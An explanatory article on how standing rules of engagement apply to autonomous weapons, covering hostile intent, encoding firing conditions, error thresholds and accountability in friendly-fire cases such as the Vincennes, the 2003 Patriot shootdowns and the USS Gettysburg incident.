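# Accountability for fire by autonomous weapons under standing rules of engagement

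## Standing rules of engagement and weapons that select their own targets

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority stating when, where, against whom and how a military force may use force. Standing rules of engagement apply at all times, including peacetime, until someone changes them; other rules cover a single operation. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A force that deploys such a weapon under standing rules has to turn those rules into a test that the machine applies by itself, and the last human decision about a given shot may come hours or months before it is fired. If the shot is a mistake, someone has to determine who is accountable for it, and the country fired on has to decide whether it has come under attack.

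### Who writes the rules, and how far they can go

Most governments classify their rules of engagement (ROE), so outsiders learn about them largely from training material. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a menu of model rules that any country could use without revealing its own. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2022) has the same purpose. According to Cole and colleagues, national authorities approve the rules, or the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations does so with national agreement. Some countries treat ROE as guidance and others as commands, but in both cases missions and tactical instructions come in separate orders.

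The United States is a partial exception to the secrecy. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy of the US standing rules of 13 June 2005 under freedom-of-information law. The Secretary of Defense approves these rules, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues them. They have no expiry date and cover military operations and routine duties outside US territory, as well as air and maritime defence of the homeland.

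A commander who needs different rules for one operation adds "supplemental measures" to the standing rules. Some of these measures cover actions that only the Secretary may approve, and commanders use the others to limit force for a particular task. A commander who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must report the restriction up the chain of command as soon as practicable.

The US rules are permissive by design. A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs approval from higher up or a supplemental measure restricts it. Cole and colleagues start from the opposite default, under which a commander must assume that, except in self-defence, anything the rules leave out is prohibited. If the rules don't mention autonomous weapons, a commander may therefore use one under a permissive set, provided no other policy prevents it, but probably may not under a restrictive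 set.

Whichever default a government picks, its rules can only narrow what the law allows. It may forbid any attack with foreseeable harm to civilians, or forbid artillery fire unless an observer can see the target, although the law of armed conflict requires neither. It cannot make an unlawful attack lawful by permitting it in the ROE, because treaties and customary law bind the government itself. Similarly, according to Cole and colleagues, commanders may restrict the rules they receive but may not authorise their forces to exceed them. A shot can therefore comply with badly drafted ROE and still be illegal, or violate the ROE without violating international law.

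### Hostile act and hostile intent

In peacetime, the most important permission is self-defence. Under the US rules, every unit commander has both the right and the obligation of unit self-defence, which means defending the unit and other US forces nearby against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. But Cole and colleagues note that some countries recognise only the right, and that some let higher authority limit it.

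A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the unit or those it protects. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force, which a commander has to infer from behaviour before any shot is fired. The US definitions also count force that directly impedes the mission of US forces as a hostile act, and the threat of such force as hostile intent.

Much then depends on the meaning of "imminent", which according to the Department of Defense "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The signs of hostile intent that Cole and colleagues list illustrate this. Some suggest a shot within seconds, such as aiming a weapon or closing to the range at which an attacker can release one. But the list also includes laying naval mines, which may lie in the water for weeks before a ship passes, and passing targeting information, where the ship under observation may never fire because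 it is guiding another attacker's missile. A commander who waited in these cases until the harm was seconds away would have lost the means of preventing it. The time left before an attack is therefore one of several factors, including the strength of the evidence for the attack and whether there will be a later chance to stop it.

This latitude means that two careful officers can watch the same boat and disagree. Cole and colleagues require both a capability to attack and an intention to do so, and they warn that no checklist will settle whether the intention exists. They suggest testing for it with a radio query, a warning, or a change of course to see whether the other vessel follows. The Department of Defense also holds that no list of actions defines hostile intent in every case, and it withheld nearly all of its own maritime examples from the released copy. Those examples would be the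 most useful part for an outsider checking a US ship's judgement against the rules.

Military lawyers have also criticised the looseness. *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that imprecise definitions in the 2005 rules have helped to give soldiers and their legal advisers a mistaken idea of when self-defence legally justifies force. Corn's *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* calls for the use-of-force provisions to be recalibrated.

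Even when hostile intent is plain, the rules limit how US forces may respond. When time and circumstances permit, they should warn the other side and give it an opportunity to withdraw. They may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues. They may use more force than the other side, but the nature, duration and scope of that force should not exceed what the defence requires.

### Forces declared hostile, and weapons control status

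Once a competent authority declares a force hostile, US units may engage it without seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. But they need positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object in their sights belongs to the declared force and is a lawful target.

Air defenders have a compact way of setting how sure a crew must be. A commander gives each unit or sector a weapons control status, which works within the rest of the ROE:

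- Weapons free: the crew may fire at anything in the air that it has not identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: the crew may fire only at what it has identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

If an aircraft has its transponder off and answers no radio call, the crew may shoot it down at weapons free but not at weapons tight, even with the same radar picture. By setting the status, the commander decides whether the crew may fire when it is unsure what an aircraft is. A stricter status protects friendly and civilian aircraft at some risk to the defenders, and a looser one does the reverse.

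### Weapons that choose

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, on 25 January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Weapons that a supervisor can override also count.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict worldwide, uses nearly the same words. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also describes how these weapons work. After activation, sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar signature, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose the specific object that triggers the weapon, probably will not know which one it will be, and cannot say exactly when or where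 the weapon will strike. None of this requires artificial intelligence. A simple mine meets the ICRC's definition, whereas the US directive excludes mines.

Remotely piloted drones and homing weapons fall outside both definitions. A remotely piloted drone may fly itself for hours, but a person watching the video picks the target and orders the shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives such drones as an example of what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons. A homing weapon steers itself after launch towards a target that a person chose. The think tank CNAS (2021) begins its history of US weapons with autonomous functions with the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo of the Second World War that followed the sound of a submarine the aircrew had picked. With an autonomous weapon, a person chooses a type of target, an area and a period, and the weapon selects the particular ship or missile to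 hit.

Militaries have long used weapons that select their own targets. The Phalanx gun, which many warships carry against incoming missiles, can search, track and fire by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. On land, the Patriot air-defence missile system has an automatic mode, and active protection systems on armoured vehicles shoot down rockets and shells without waiting for the crew. These systems can fire automatically because an attack may leave the crew too little time to respond. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about half a minute, and the crew may need most of that time to agree on what it is.

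According to the ICRC, armed forces have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars, warships and similar military objects, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. It also sees these limits loosening as developers widen the range of targets and build "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to strike.

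Phalanx also shows why definitions of autonomous weapons stay contested. The same gun is autonomous in one switch position but not in another, so the label describes a mode of use more than a piece of equipment. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) found that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

ROE already formally govern these weapons. The directive, whose text CNAS (2023) annotated, requires the people who authorise, direct or operate them to follow the applicable ROE. *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), proposes regulating military AI through ROE because international law has no specific guidance on it. Deveraux (2026) finds a gap in existing policy over how commanders should employ lethal autonomous weapons,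 and proposes filling it with considerations of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

There is also a practical difficulty, because armed forces wrote ROE for people. Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, called ROE "a matter of training, not lawyering", and Cole and colleagues recommend summary cards and exercises built on realistic scenarios. After enough of those exercises, a sailor develops a feel for what a threatening approach looks like. A machine needs a firing condition, the test on sensor data that must be met before it fires, and somebody has to write that test down.

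### The patrol-boat example

A hypothetical case illustrates these terms. In peacetime, States A and B claim the same stretch of sea, and neither has declared the other's forces hostile. State A patrols the area with an armed uncrewed vessel authorized to fire in response to hostile intent. One night, a State B patrol boat turns towards the vessel at high speed and does not answer its radio warning. The vessel's software classifies the approach as hostile intent, and the vessel opens fire, sinking the patrol boat and killing some of its crew. The patrol boat had not fired. State B says the crew only wanted a closer look at an unknown vessel.

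Several people in State A had a part in the sinking, but none of them picked out the patrol boat as a target. A senior figure in the defence ministry wrote the rules and approved them eight months earlier, allowing vessels of this type to fire on hostile intent. Programmers at a contractor turned "hostile intent" into a firing condition that combines speed, course, range and failure to answer a warning. A ministry official reviewed the test results and approved the weapon for service. A naval commander set the patrol area and activated the vessel six days before the sinking. On the night of the sinking, a watch officer ashore was supervising the vessel and three others on a screen, and had twenty seconds between the alert and the first round to stop it from firing.

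Nobody had declared State B's forces hostile, so permission to fire depended on the boat's conduct, not its identity. Closing in and ignoring a warning are both on Cole and colleagues' list of possible signs, but a patrol boat may also do both when its crew is curious and its radio is off. Phalanx's job is very different, because there is no innocent explanation for an incoming missile.

The vessel's status also complicates self-defence. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* sets out the US Navy's view that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship with no crew or commanding officer aboard. If State A agrees, the vessel looks like a unit, and unit self-defence seems to apply to it. But State A had no one on board to protect, and Cole and colleagues point out that some countries' laws restrict deadly force in defence of property. Even if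 the software read the patrol boat correctly, State A may therefore have to explain why its rules allowed a machine to kill to save an uncrewed vessel.

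## How a rule of engagement becomes a machine's firing condition

A standing rule such as "fire on demonstrated hostile intent" requires an officer to make a difficult judgment about what counts as hostile intent. Before the vessel in the patrol-boat example can fire under the same rule, people have to decide which sensor readings count as hostile intent and how strong each reading must be.

### From the sentence to the test

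The contractor's programmers start with the signs a trained officer would look for and keep those the vessel can measure. The values in this table are invented, but a real list would probably look similar.

| Sign of hostile intent | What the sensors measure | Possible test | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | Movement of the radar track | Above 25 knots | The crew is hurrying to inspect an unknown vessel |
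| Heading for the vessel | Bearing and range over time | Would pass within 200 metres | The crew wants to read the markings on the hull |
| Within weapon range | Radar range | Under 1,500 metres | The vessel itself closed the distance |
| Radar emissions | Signals from a fire-control radar | Any lock-on | The crew is tracking the vessel as a routine precaution |
| No answer to warnings | Silence on the radio | Two warnings in 60 seconds | The radio is off or on another channel |

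The second test relies on an old rule of seamanship. If the bearing to another ship stays the same while its range falls, the two ships are on a collision course. Software generalises this by calculating the closest point of approach, which is the smallest distance the ships will reach if neither changes course or speed.

The programmers then have to combine the tests. If they require all five, the vessel will hold fire against a boat that attacks with a machine gun or a load of explosives, because neither needs a fire-control radar. If any one test is enough, the vessel will fire on speed alone. State A's programmers drop the emissions test and require the other four. The vessel can then fire on an attacker that has no radar, but it can also fire without the sign that is hardest to explain as innocent.

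The software also needs a test for when to stop. The usual rules allow force only while the threat continues, so the software should cancel the engagement if an approaching boat slows or turns away. Somebody must decide how far the boat has to turn, and what the software should do if the radar loses it behind a swell for ten seconds.

A reviewer could defend each of these choices, but in making them the programmers have written a checklist for hostile intent. The Sanremo handbook warns that no checklist can settle whether such intent exists.

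### Aegis and the captain's doctrine

Navies have used software like this for decades, mainly against missiles. Charles Roe's *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations* (1991) describes a program for defending US ships against anti-ship missiles. The program picked out threats by identity, closest point of approach, position, rate of movement and emissions, then ranked them by the time left to engage. Under its specification, ROE would help determine which weapon to use and how many missiles to fire. Roe wrote that the system also determined the "hostile intent" of each track under the selected doctrine and ROE.

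The process typically took 20 to 70 seconds from detection to engagement. The program could complete it without an operator, though an operator could override it at any time. If the system lost track of a target it had already assigned to a weapon, it used an extrapolated position until it could end the engagement. This is sensible against a missile but would be a poor choice against a patrol boat, whose crew could decide to break off an attack.

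Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, gives the crew much more say over the firing condition. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), its radar can track more than 100 targets, and a computer-based command and decision element forms its core. The crew controls that computer through "doctrine statements", which are small programs that set how the system responds to a given type of threat. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), which draws on a visit to an Aegis training centre and interviews with a former destroyer captain named Galluch, describes four settings:

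- Manual: the crew engages each radar track itself.
- Semi-Auto: the computer prepares part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM: the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
- Auto-Special: the system fires at anything that meets the statement's parameters unless a person stops it.

A captain can mix these settings, for example by choosing Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which leave less time for a decision. Auto-Special is mainly for attacks with so many missiles that a watch team of ten or twelve people could miss some.

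A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting the doctrine statements months before the ship sails, based on the expected missions and the intelligence on the region. The captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the statements against local traffic to see whether any of it would trigger them in peacetime. During the test, a hardware switch cuts the voltage to the weapons so that a badly written statement cannot fire them. Only the captain, or a watch officer to whom the captain has delegated the authority in writing, may activate doctrine.

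Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, because his crew could fire quickly without it. In the demonstration described in *Army of None*, a manual shot took less than a minute and an Auto-Special shot took a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the key that disabled the weapons, and used it to disable them again as soon as the missile launched. The crew could also destroy the missile in flight.

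An Aegis captain thus approves the firing condition, sees it tested in local waters, decides when to switch it on and has a crew on board that can stop it. State A divides those tasks among a ministry, a contractor, a test official, a naval commander and a watch officer ashore. Its vessel is more like the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, whose crews chose among a handful of modes that designers had written years earlier. It also has no crew on board to stop it. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the argument that Aegis is a precedent for unsupervised weapons. He says the proper comparison would be to set a ship to Auto-Special, turn it towards enemy territory and have everybody get off.

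### What the test leaves out

The firing condition includes only what the programmers anticipated and the sensors can detect. The ICRC considers generalised target profiles especially unsuitable for objects that become military targets through their use or purpose, because recognising this depends on subtle contextual cues. Its analysis concerns armed conflict, but the difficulty is at least as great in peacetime, when even a warship is a legitimate target only because of what it is doing.

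The context can also change after activation. The ICRC would require commanders to allow in advance for every reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike. State A's vessel had been on patrol for six days when it sank the boat. In that time the two governments might have agreed to talks, or State B might have announced a search for a missing fishing crew, without any change in the vessel's radar picture. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists such a change among the possible causes of failure, alongside coding errors and jamming. This kind of failure is hard to test for because every component works.

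Unanswered warnings are weak evidence of hostility too. In 1988 the Aegis warship USS *Vincennes* sent several warnings on military and civilian frequencies to an aircraft flying towards it over the Persian Gulf, and received no response. The captain concluded that the aircraft was an Iranian fighter and ordered his crew to fire. It was an airliner, and all 290 people on board died. A crew may not respond because they are hostile, because they did not hear the warning, or because they did not realise it was meant for them. An officer with enough time can try another channel or a signal lamp. Software that tests for a reply records the silence and moves on to the next condition, unless somebody has programmed it to try something else.

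The third loss is a person's freedom to hold fire when the rules permit a shot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an incident from the 1999 Kosovo air campaign. A US aircrew launched a guided missile at the reported position of a Serbian radar. When the camera picture cleared in the last seconds, the officer steering the missile saw what looked like a church steeple and diverted it into an empty field. The crew had permission to attack but chose not to. A program that fires whenever the rule's condition is true removes that choice, because it turns permission to fire into an instruction to fire.

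Stanislav Petrov went further and departed from his instructions. In 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre when its computers showed five incoming US missiles. Soviet doctrine required him to report an attack, but he thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Scharre points out that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have followed its program. A programmer could have included a test for implausibly small attacks, but would have had to foresee the problem.

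Both stories show that a person can react to a fact that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. They don't show how often people hold fire when they should, and the human captain and crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner.

### How sure the machine has to be

How likely must an attack be before the machine should fire? That depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the approaching boat really is attacking, C_f the cost of firing wrongly and C_m the cost of failing to fire at a real attacker. If the vessel fires, it makes a mistake only when the boat is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_m. Firing is the cheaper choice when

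p > C_f/(C_f + C_m).

The numbers in this section are illustrations, not estimates for any real weapon. Suppose that C_f is 10 and C_m is 100, because a missed attacker would sink a ship with its crew. The threshold is then 10/110, or about 0.09, so firing meets the threshold even if ten out of eleven such boats are harmless. Now suppose that C_f is 1,000, because a wrong shot may start a war. The threshold rises to 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91, even if the boat and the radar picture are the same as before.

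The formula is simplified: it omits the option of warning the boat again or moving away, and it doesn't account for who is harmed. State A suffers if its vessel is sunk, but a mistaken attack kills people from State B, so State A may be tempted to set C_f too low. The formula also isn't a legal test, because a boat with a one-in-eleven chance of attacking has hardly "demonstrated" hostile intent, however little harm a mistake would do.

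Still, any firing condition implies a threshold of this kind, even though nobody enters C_f into the vessel's software. By choosing 25 knots and 1,500 metres, the programmers accept some proportion of mistakes, whether or not anyone has calculated it. The ministry approved this condition eight months before the sinking. If relations with State B have since deteriorated so far that one sinking could start a war, the right threshold has risen from 0.09 to 0.91, but the vessel still fires at the same speed and range.

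Governments revise their rules as politics change. Forces News' *Turning the tide* covers a British decision to let the Royal Navy monitor and track Russian warships in a slightly different way, after activity by Russian vessels increased by 30% in two years. A crewed ship can apply new rules once its officers have read and understood them. For an autonomous weapon, someone may also have to change the firing condition and retest it. State A could prepare several conditions in advance and switch between them by radio, much as an air-defence commander changes the weapons control status. This would help as long as the radio link worked and someone remembered to switch.

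Scharre distinguishes patrolling with an autonomous weapon from launching a single-use one. Launching a loitering munition that cannot return is already a decision to use force. But a country can send a reusable armed drone on patrol before any fighting, and if the drone is fully autonomous, the country may be delegating to it the decision to start hostilities. He thinks it plausible that states would do this in a period of tension, partly because they would not be risking a crew.

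### Rare attackers and many encounters

State A needs to know p to use the threshold, and p can be very low even when the classifier is highly accurate. Suppose 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, and the software detects 99% of hostile contacts and misreads only 1% of harmless ones as hostile. Out of 100,000 contacts, it detects 99 of the 100 hostile ones and misreads 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. If the vessel fires every time the software reports hostile intent, it engages 1,098 contacts, of which only 99, or about 9%, are hostile.

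The exact share, 9.02%, is just below the more permissive threshold (9.09% before rounding) and far below the stricter one of 91%. To reach 91% with attackers this rare, the software would have to misread only about 1 in 10,000 harmless contacts, a hundredfold improvement. That improvement would also be hard to prove, because by a common statistical rule of thumb, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless encounters without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000.

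Adding more tests may help less than it seems, because the signs are not independent and a harmless boat can show several at once. A crew that wants a closer look at an unknown vessel will approach fast, head straight for it and come within range, all for the same reason. If the boat's radio is also off, it meets State A's entire firing condition.

The reliability of an alert also changes with the political situation. If 1 contact in 10 were hostile, the same software would be right in about 92% of engagements. A crisis may therefore make an alert more likely to be correct by raising the share of hostile contacts. It may also fill the area with patrol boats whose nervous crews behave aggressively without intending to attack, and it makes the consequences of a mistake worse. The programmers cannot know eight months ahead which of these effects will be strongest.

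Supervision can reduce the error rate, but small risks accumulate over many encounters. If the chance of wrongful fire is 1% per encounter with a harmless boat, and the watch officer ashore stops nine out of ten mistaken engagements, the chance falls to 0.1%. Over 1,000 encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful shot is still about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). Four vessels that each met five such boats a day would have 1,000 encounters in 50 days.

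The 2003 Patriot losses illustrate how the risk of error accumulates with repeated exposure. Scharre notes that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which may have given the batteries millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

The 63% figure assumes that each encounter is independent, which understates the risk of repeated mistakes. Scharre argues that identical weapons share the same flaws, whereas people tend to make different mistakes in the same situation. If one of State A's vessels misreads a manoeuvre, the other three probably will too. Shared flaws can make the first mistake less likely within a given period, because the errors are concentrated in a few situations. But once such a situation arises, several vessels may fire wrongly before anyone understands why.

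### Writing restraint into software

One of the best-known proposals for encoding rules of engagement (ROE) is the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). This software component checks each lethal action against constraints taken from the law of war and the ROE before the robot carries it out, and blocks the action if it violates a prohibition.

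This approach suits rules that refer to something measurable. A US system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases already does something similar. According to Scharre, it automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms the target before it fires. Hostile intent is harder to encode. The governor can block fire at a boat that the software has classified as harmless, but if the software is wrong, the governor receives the same wrong classification as the rest of the system.

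Other proposals would give the software more discretion. Roe suggested in 1991 that engagement rules could become part of an "adaptive doctrine", and reported that developers were considering using artificial intelligence to make key changes of doctrine as conditions changed. Matthew Corbett's "Commander's Intent for Machines", in a Modern War Institute collection (2026), discusses controlling uncrewed systems when communications are poor. Software that adapts to new circumstances could avoid some of the problems of a fixed threshold, but it could also apply a threshold that no official had approved.

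Arkin argues more broadly that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot has no fear or anger, and it does not need to shoot first to survive. A sailor who waits to be certain may die, whereas State A can accept the loss of an uncrewed vessel, which lowers C_m in the formula. If C_m falls from 100 to 10, the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.5 when C_f is 10, and from 0.91 to 0.99 when C_f is 1,000. State A could even forbid the vessel to fire until somebody had fired at it. Under that rule, the vessel would not have fired on the patrol boat, whose crew only wanted a closer look.

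Some kinds of pressure also affect machines less than people. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off, and its crew missed details they should have noticed. The airliner was on a normal commercial route with its transponder working. *Army of None* argues that Aegis, running well-written doctrine, should not have fired at it, so a firing condition might have saved the 290 people aboard.

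But a machine holds fire only as long as its firing condition requires. State A authorised its vessel to fire on hostile intent, as if it had a crew, even though there was nobody on board to protect. C_m is also not always low for an uncrewed weapon. If the vessel is escorting a troopship, waiting for the first shot puts the people on the troopship at risk. A close-in gun cannot do its job if it waits to see whether an incoming missile hits.

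Opponents will also learn how the machine behaves. Scharre calls the exploitation of predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". If State B discovers that the vessel never fires first, its boats can block the vessel's path or tow it away. If State B learns that the threshold is 25 knots, its boats can approach at 24. State A may respond by loosening the firing condition, which would make the vessel more likely to fire on a crew that approaches out of curiosity.

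## Cases of mistaken fire and who answered for them

In most known cases of mistaken fire by automated weapons, a person could have stopped the shot. Scharre classifies automated systems by the person's role. A semi-autonomous system (human "in the loop") waits for a person's approval before acting, a supervised system ("on the loop") acts unless a person intervenes, and a fully autonomous system ("out of the loop") acts without anyone being able to intervene in time. Of the seven incidents below, only the Russian drone strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 appears to have been fully autonomous. In the other six, a crew or a pilot was at the controls.

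### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655, 1988

This is the closest real case to the patrol-boat example, because the United States was not at war with Iran and the captain fired on what he took for hostile intent. The rules he was following had changed a year earlier. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not fire in its own defence. The Navy relieved the *Stark*'s captain and reprimanded him. The United States then revised the rules for the Gulf to make it clear that a captain did not have to wait to be hit before firing.

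On 3 July 1988 the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* tracked the airliner correctly after it took off from Bandar Abbas. The recorded data show it climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But the large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare altitude readings on a smaller screen. One later explanation for the confusion is that the computer renumbered the airliner's track and gave the old number to another aircraft, which was descending.

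The crew misread this information. A sailor reported a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, which he may have picked up from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. Rogers authorised two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had watched the same aircraft and did not consider it a threat.

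Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that some of the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report. He held that Rogers had acted reasonably, and he put much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a gun battle.

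The Navy punished nobody. A senior commander wanted a letter of censure for the officer coordinating the ship's air defence, but the Secretary of Defense rejected it. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, without admitting legal liability.

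The Navy had punished one captain for failing to fire and excused another for firing wrongly. A captain who knew about both outcomes had a personal reason to fire when in doubt. He would act as if C_f, the threshold formula's term for the harm of firing wrongly, were smaller than it was.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's rules allowed it to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

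According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot software classified the Tornado as such a missile because of how it was flying. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The British investigators thought the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed without the crew noticing.

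The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They lacked their full communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, and so had a poor picture of what else was in the air. They fired, and the British investigators accepted that the crew had complied with the self-defence rules then in force.

The investigators were more critical of the firing condition. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile found around the world. They thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. They also criticised rules and training that led crews to fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited to fire, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

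Automation played a larger part in the second shooting, on 2 April. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. According to *Army of None*, a battery then detected what looked like a ballistic missile, probably a false track caused by interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, but the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired without an order to fire. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

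The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot review in January 2005. The panel credited Patriot with success against Iraqi ballistic missiles but found that its friend-or-foe identification equipment had performed poorly and that its units were not well connected to the rest of the air-defence network. It also found that Patriot operated too automatically for airspace full of friendly aircraft, and called for operators to be more involved and have more control.

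Neither shooting is known to have led to a criminal trial. It is hard to see whom a court could have tried for the loss of the Tornado, since the crew had followed rules and software that the Army gave them. The people who set the broad missile criteria did so long before the war, for a weapon that might have to fight in many places.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, and its air defenders expected retaliation. The authorities had left the airspace open to airliners. The unit's procedures required the operator to get approval from a command centre before firing.

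The weapon was a Tor, a mobile Russian-made missile launcher with its own radar. According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation investigators, the crew had not realigned the launcher with north after the unit moved that night. Its bearings were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner leaving Tehran's airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator reported the target, but his message did not reach the command centre. He fired without receiving an answer, and fired again about half a minute later.

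Iran denied for three days that it had shot the aircraft down, then admitted it and blamed human error. A Canadian government team that examined the evidence in 2021 found nothing to show that the shooting was planned, but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the decisions that made it possible, including leaving the airspace open.

In April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the commander of the Tor unit to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. An association of the victims' families rejected the proceedings as a sham that had spared senior officials. Iran has offered $150,000 for each victim. In Canada, where many of the passengers lived, an Ontario court found in 2024 that the airline had been negligent in letting the flight leave, which allowed for larger payments from the airline.

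### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* when it shot down one of the carrier's jets over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The ships were under attack from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The *Gettysburg* had arrived in the Red Sea only days before the shootdown. A captain in these conditions may fire at an incoming missile in self-defence.

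Several of the systems meant to identify the jets were faulty. Link 16, the network US ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigators on frequent IFF failures aboard the cruiser, which the sailors on watch did not know about. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage so a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems.

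The ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s returning to the carrier were labeled "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Captain Justin Hodges decided to shoot, and his ship launched two missiles within about a minute. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two aviators had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

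Others in the strike group quickly noticed that something was wrong. Air Force Times reports that the group's lawyer saw friendly markings on a supposed missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Scharre argues that the damage a failing system can do depends partly on how long a person takes to correct it. In principle a crew keeps that time short, but in this case the crew was part of the failure.

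The investigators called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. TWZ reports that they judged the decision against "the totality of information available" to Hodges. This seems a stricter test than Crowe applied in 1988, when he excused Rogers for acting on what his crew had told him. The investigators also found causes beyond the ship. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting.

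The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) states only that the service took "appropriate accountability actions", and the published investigation omits the names and any punishments. A senior officer told reporters that the actions covered all the operators involved and that he felt no obligation to publish them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group.

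The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Another officer told reporters that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet. Hodges lost his command because of a shot partly caused by a fault common to many ships, although the investigators held that he could have understood and reduced the risk.

### Kuwait, 2026

The most recent friendly-fire case involves less automation. On 2 March 2026, during the US air campaign against Iran, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) quotes US Central Command as saying that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired one missile at each jet.

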